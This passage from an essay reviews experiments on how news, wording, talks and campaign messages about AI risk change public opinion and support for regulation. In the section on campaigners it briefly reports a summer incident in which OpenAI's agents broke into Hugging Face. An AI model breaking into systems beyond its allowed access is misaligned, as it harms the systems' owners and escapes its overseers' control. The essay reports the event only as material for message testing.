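The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, although worry about those harms should have fallen if the critics were right. This rise was 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, where it could have been due to chance.

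The critics' best evidence comes from the second experiment, where people who saw the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, so a few could appear correct by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. In the third and largest experiment, the estimate was instead a rise of 0.11 points.

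People in every group considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes. In a University of Zurich news release, Gilardi concluded that public debate should not be "either-or". The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which sides with those who fear catastrophe, welcomes the result. It notes that Hoes had announced the result with a dismissive phrase about "sci-fi doom", and so any bias she had was probably against it.

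The experiments are weaker evidence about politics. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a parliament that spends a week on extinction has less time for biased hiring software. Critics who worry about officials' time and research money could accept all of Hoes and Gilardi's figures and still object.

### Style and content

Writers often use anthropomorphic language, which gives human traits to machines, as when they say that a program "thinks" or "decides". Critics also fear that this language misleads readers about what AI can do.

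*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used two edited versions of published articles to test whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views of it. One version said that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. Between January and May 2026, 718 Americans read seven or eight pages of one version, about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is to blame for harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society.

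The choice of words made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which are numbers showing how many times better the results fit one hypothesis than another. When they combined the data for both kinds of technology, the results favoured "no effect" on 12 of 13 measures and were unclear on the other.

A further 97 people read unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Their opinion of AI's effect on society worsened. The results were about 147,000 times more likely if this change was real than if there was no change, a ratio called the Bayes factor. The readers also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of about 37. Surprisingly, their views on loss of control, the danger closest to the articles' subject, did not clearly change. Their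 views on whether AI would replace human workers stayed much the same.

This comparison suggests that content matters much more than style, but the evidence on content is weaker. Hou and colleagues compared the two styles between randomly assigned groups, but they compared readers of the catastrophe articles only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after reading. If the later ones described harder tasks for testers, confidence would have fallen whatever people read. The question about society stayed the same, so that result is more reliable. Comparing these readers with the 718 people who answered the same questions after reading neutral articles would remove most of the doubt.

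The style of a message may have some effect on trust in AI, which Hou and colleagues did not ask about directly. In two German experiments by Silva Luna (2026), 862 people read an article about AI and 868 others talked to a chatbot. Readers trusted AI more when the article emphasised progress instead of risk, and more still when it described AI in machine-like terms, though both effects were modest. In the chatbot experiment, emphasising progress increased trust only indirectly, by making people less afraid.

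### From scale points to people

Researchers use different scales, so their results are hard to compare. The table therefore shows each change as a percentage of its scale's range. For instance, a fall of 0.80 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 0.80 out of a possible 6, or 13%. These percentages are only a rough guide, because people spread their answers more widely on some scales than on others.

| Message | Question | Change | Share of the scale |
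|---|---|---|---|
| Mock article on AI's risks, May 2024 | AI's effect on jobs, health care and other areas | −0.80 | 13% |
| The same article | Support for federal regulation | +0.21 | 4% |
| Text on AI's electricity use (Brodeur and colleagues) | AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | 15% |
| The same text | AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | 5% |
| The same text | Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | 3% |
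| Catastrophe headlines (Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment) | AI's capability to cause a catastrophe | +0.25 | 6% |
| Fearful sentence instead of a hopeful one, 2020 | Support for AI | −0.18 | 5% |

The texts changed opinions most on the subjects they discussed. Support for regulation moved by only 3% or 4% of the scale, perhaps because it was already high. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the comparison group's average support was 42 on a scale from −100 to 100.

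The same average change can come from many people changing their views slightly or a few changing them a lot. Suppose that 100 people read the unfavourable article from May 2024 and their support for regulation rises by 0.21 points on average. Their answers then add up to 21 points more than they otherwise would have. Perhaps 21 people each chose an answer one step higher, or perhaps seven people each moved up three steps while the other 93 did not move. If some readers moved down, the upward moves must add up to more than 21 points. The experimenters asked each person only once, after the reading, so they could not tell how many people had changed their minds.

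A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 recorded changes in individuals' views of AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed the survey both before and after. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent if its developers went largely unimpeded.

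The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, but most people did not move at all. Of the 89, 54 chose the same answer both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. An average rise of 6.4 points among 89 people makes about 570 points in all. If the moves up and down were about equal in size, each was roughly

570 / (29 − 6) ≈ 25 percentage points

The modest average change therefore came from a minority who changed their minds substantially. The share who put the probability at 40% or higher rose from 57% to 65%.

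The Harvard figures cannot show how such a talk would affect the public. The audience chose to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the danger at about 50% or more. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%. Only about half of the 180 people present answered both surveys, and those who disliked the talk may have been less willing to answer the second.

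There was also no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed without the talk. Some people may have given a higher figure because they thought the speaker wanted one, or because they thought harder when asked a second time. The organisers could have addressed this by randomly assigning half of the applicants to a later talk and questioning both halves at the same time.

Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of 15 people who said they had known a little about the subject, nine raised their probability and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered it. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and an impressive talk could make listeners feel that they had known little. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) provides better evidence that informed people are harder to persuade.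 AI experts who read articles on safety became slightly more concerned about AI catastrophe, whose probability is known in slang as P(doom), but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

### When people hear both sides

Outside experiments, people hear warnings and promises about AI together. In the 2020 experiment, some respondents read both the hopeful and the fearful sentence. Their average support for AI was 2.55, between the averages of the groups that read only one. The two messages may have cancelled out, but the evidence for this is weak because the average did not differ clearly from any other group's.

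The University of Maryland ran a longer exercise between 30 July and 7 August 2025, soon after the White House released its AI Action Plan (Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In it, 1,202 adults read briefings on several proposals, along with arguments for and against them. Experts on each side had checked that these were the strongest arguments available. Respondents judged how convincing each argument was before deciding on the proposals.

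Arguments against testing and auditing AI that makes important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, convinced between 59% and 69% of respondents. One of these arguments was that so much caution would hurt innovation. Arguments in favour convinced between 77% and 84%, so at least 36% must have found arguments on both sides convincing (59 + 77 − 100). In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in March 2024.

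The same survey tested a form of the race argument. Respondents considering a treaty to ban autonomous weapons read that restraint could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. At least 60% found this convincing, yet 74% supported the treaty, so at least a third of respondents found the argument convincing and still wanted the ban. However, support for the treaty had fallen from 81% in 2024, while support for testing had barely changed.

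The Maryland survey is a better guide to considered opinion than a single question, but it cannot show whether the arguments changed people's views or only gave them reasons for what they already thought. Every respondent read the arguments, so there was no comparison group that answered without them. The respondents also came from opt-in panels.

### Who is believed

Brodeur and colleagues also told half of the readers that the information came from a scientist and half that it came from a news article. The source made almost no difference. Only one of many answers, a preference about refrigerators, changed clearly. But scientists and journalists are both fairly ordinary sources for such facts, so the result does not show that people would believe an AI company as readily.

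*Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) found that Americans view AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI scientists' work has unintended consequences. Political views predicted opinions of AI scientists less well than opinions of the other two groups. Dror Walter, who led the research, told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in 2025 that AI had not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Democrats and Republicans are now moving apart on AI, so a speaker's party may soon influence audiences more than the speaker's profession does.

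Agreement among scientists may persuade people more than a single scientist does. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about scientific consensus raised support for AI that serves social purposes. This helps campaigners only on questions where scientists agree, and scientists disagree about existential risk.

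An experiment in China in April 2026 compared a fuller range of sources (Zhang, 2026, dataset *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). It varied how visible the risks were and whether information about AI came from scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. The 635 participants were split into 12 groups of about 53 people, too few to detect any but large differences between sources.

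### How long the effects last

The experiments with articles, headlines and sentences all measured opinions within minutes of people reading them, and the Harvard survey did not continue after the event. Brodeur and colleagues called for research on how long such effects last and what repeated messages do, as did the paper on the 2020 experiment. The students who watched *Robot and Frank* still had a clearer idea of care robots two weeks later, but people may remember a whole film longer than a page of text.

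National polls suggest that most effects fade or cancel out. Pew's measure of concern has hardly moved since 2023, despite a great deal of alarming news. If each alarming article permanently lowered its readers' opinion of AI by as much as the mock article did in May 2024, nearly everyone would give the lowest possible rating after reading a dozen. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper, might give AI a worse rating on Monday after reading about fake diagnoses, then return to her usual opinion by Friday, after her chatbot finds an error in an invoice.

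Small effects could still add up when many messages point the same way, as Hou and colleagues note about language. To test this, researchers would have to send people articles every week for several months and question them again after a break. Such a study would cost more than a ten-minute survey, but it would be much closer to how people learn about AI.

### What campaigners say

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes how opponents of AI regulation in the United States have formed several super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, to help elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. It compares this with the cryptocurrency industry's successful lobbying.

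The industry's public arguments seem less effective than its access to politicians. Praise for AI's benefits did not reduce support for regulation in the May 2024 experiment, and Brodeur and colleagues found a fall of only 4.2 points out of 200, which could have been chance. Most people in the Maryland survey found the argument about innovation at least somewhat convincing but still chose regulation. In the 2019 experiment on an arms race, a call to stay ahead of China had no detectable effect. But a company does not need to win over the public if voters care more about other issues, because its money can help a friendly candidate win on taxes or crime.

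Campaigners for AI safety disagree about what to say. Trippenbach and colleagues, who include campaigners and communication specialists, want to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They base this partly on a test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of 18 messages and chose the most and the least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of six themes, although the paper's summary implies that it came last in every group.

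This method measures which message people prefer, not whether a message changes their views. A warning about extinction could lose every comparison and still raise concern, and the headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did raise concern. Trippenbach and colleagues reply, in effect, that people avoid reminders of death and find AI takeover too remote from their own lives. Participants in an experiment read the message they are given, but people can scroll past it on their phones. Jobs also have a weakness as a campaign theme. People in the campaigners' focus groups cared about jobs, but they often saw retraining as their personal responsibility and seldom thought of political action.

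Other campaigners think warnings of catastrophe can work if they begin with a real event. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports focus groups in which an early script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants dismissed future dangers as fearmongering. Engagious then replaced the references to the three men with an account of the summer's break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engagious calls the incident "science fiction becoming science reality", and participants found the new script much more persuasive.

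The change added a real event but also removed three famous businessmen whom many people distrust. Focus groups are also small, and one person's horror can influence the rest. Still, the finding fits the Budapest interviews, in which students treated robot uprisings as exaggerated because they came from films. Most focus group participants had not heard of the incident, which may help explain why national polls barely moved after it.

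A third approach is to talk about power. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for advocates, recommends saying which corporations control AI, whose interests it serves and who bears the risks. According to the guide, this increases support for regulation. The message matches what Americans already believe about AI companies, so it may be better at turning existing mistrust into political demands than at creating more mistrust.

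The tone of a message matters as well as its theme. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, fearful messages about AI catastrophe raised the sense of danger most, but hopeful ones raised support for regulation most, because they also made people think that rules would work. Campaigners who frighten their audience without offering a remedy may do little more than worry people.

### Reassuring, warning or informing

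These choices reflect a dispute about what messages on AI should achieve. People who want to reassure the public believe that exaggerated fear will delay useful medicines and better services. The editors of *Nature*, who want action on present harms, complained in 2023 about "fearmongering narratives about existential risks". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. One argument for warning people is that a danger that could kill everyone deserves attention even if it is unlikely, just as a household insures against a fire it does not expect. The disagreement is then about whether the probability is high enough to take seriously, which no experiment on messages can settle.

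Another objection is that campaigners could win support for a law while hiding their main reason for wanting it. Engagious planned to start with people's everyday concerns about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about jobs and children will create demand for measures against the larger dangers. Starting with familiar concerns is not dishonest in itself, since teachers also start from what their pupils know. But people cannot judge a reason that is hidden from them, and may feel used when they discover it.

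O'Neill's aim of well-placed trust is harder to achieve than reassurance or alarm, and accurate statements alone are not enough. Brodeur and colleagues took both of their texts from published research, but the texts moved opinion in opposite directions, and readers could not learn from either whether AI saves more energy than it uses. Readers of each text also rated their own knowledge of the subject about four or five points lower, on a 100-point scale, than people who had read nothing. At Harvard, by contrast, people left more confident in their estimates, and the newcomers gained the most confidence after about an hour.

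Neither result shows whose views ended up more accurate, though losing confidence may be the healthier response to a difficult subject. Researchers could test accuracy by asking questions with known answers, such as how much electricity data centres used last year or how often a medical program misses a tumour, and checking whether a message improves people's answers. They could also apply the causal test of Jacovi, Miller and colleagues by telling some readers that a company passed an independent safety test and others that it failed, then comparing the two groups' trust in the company.
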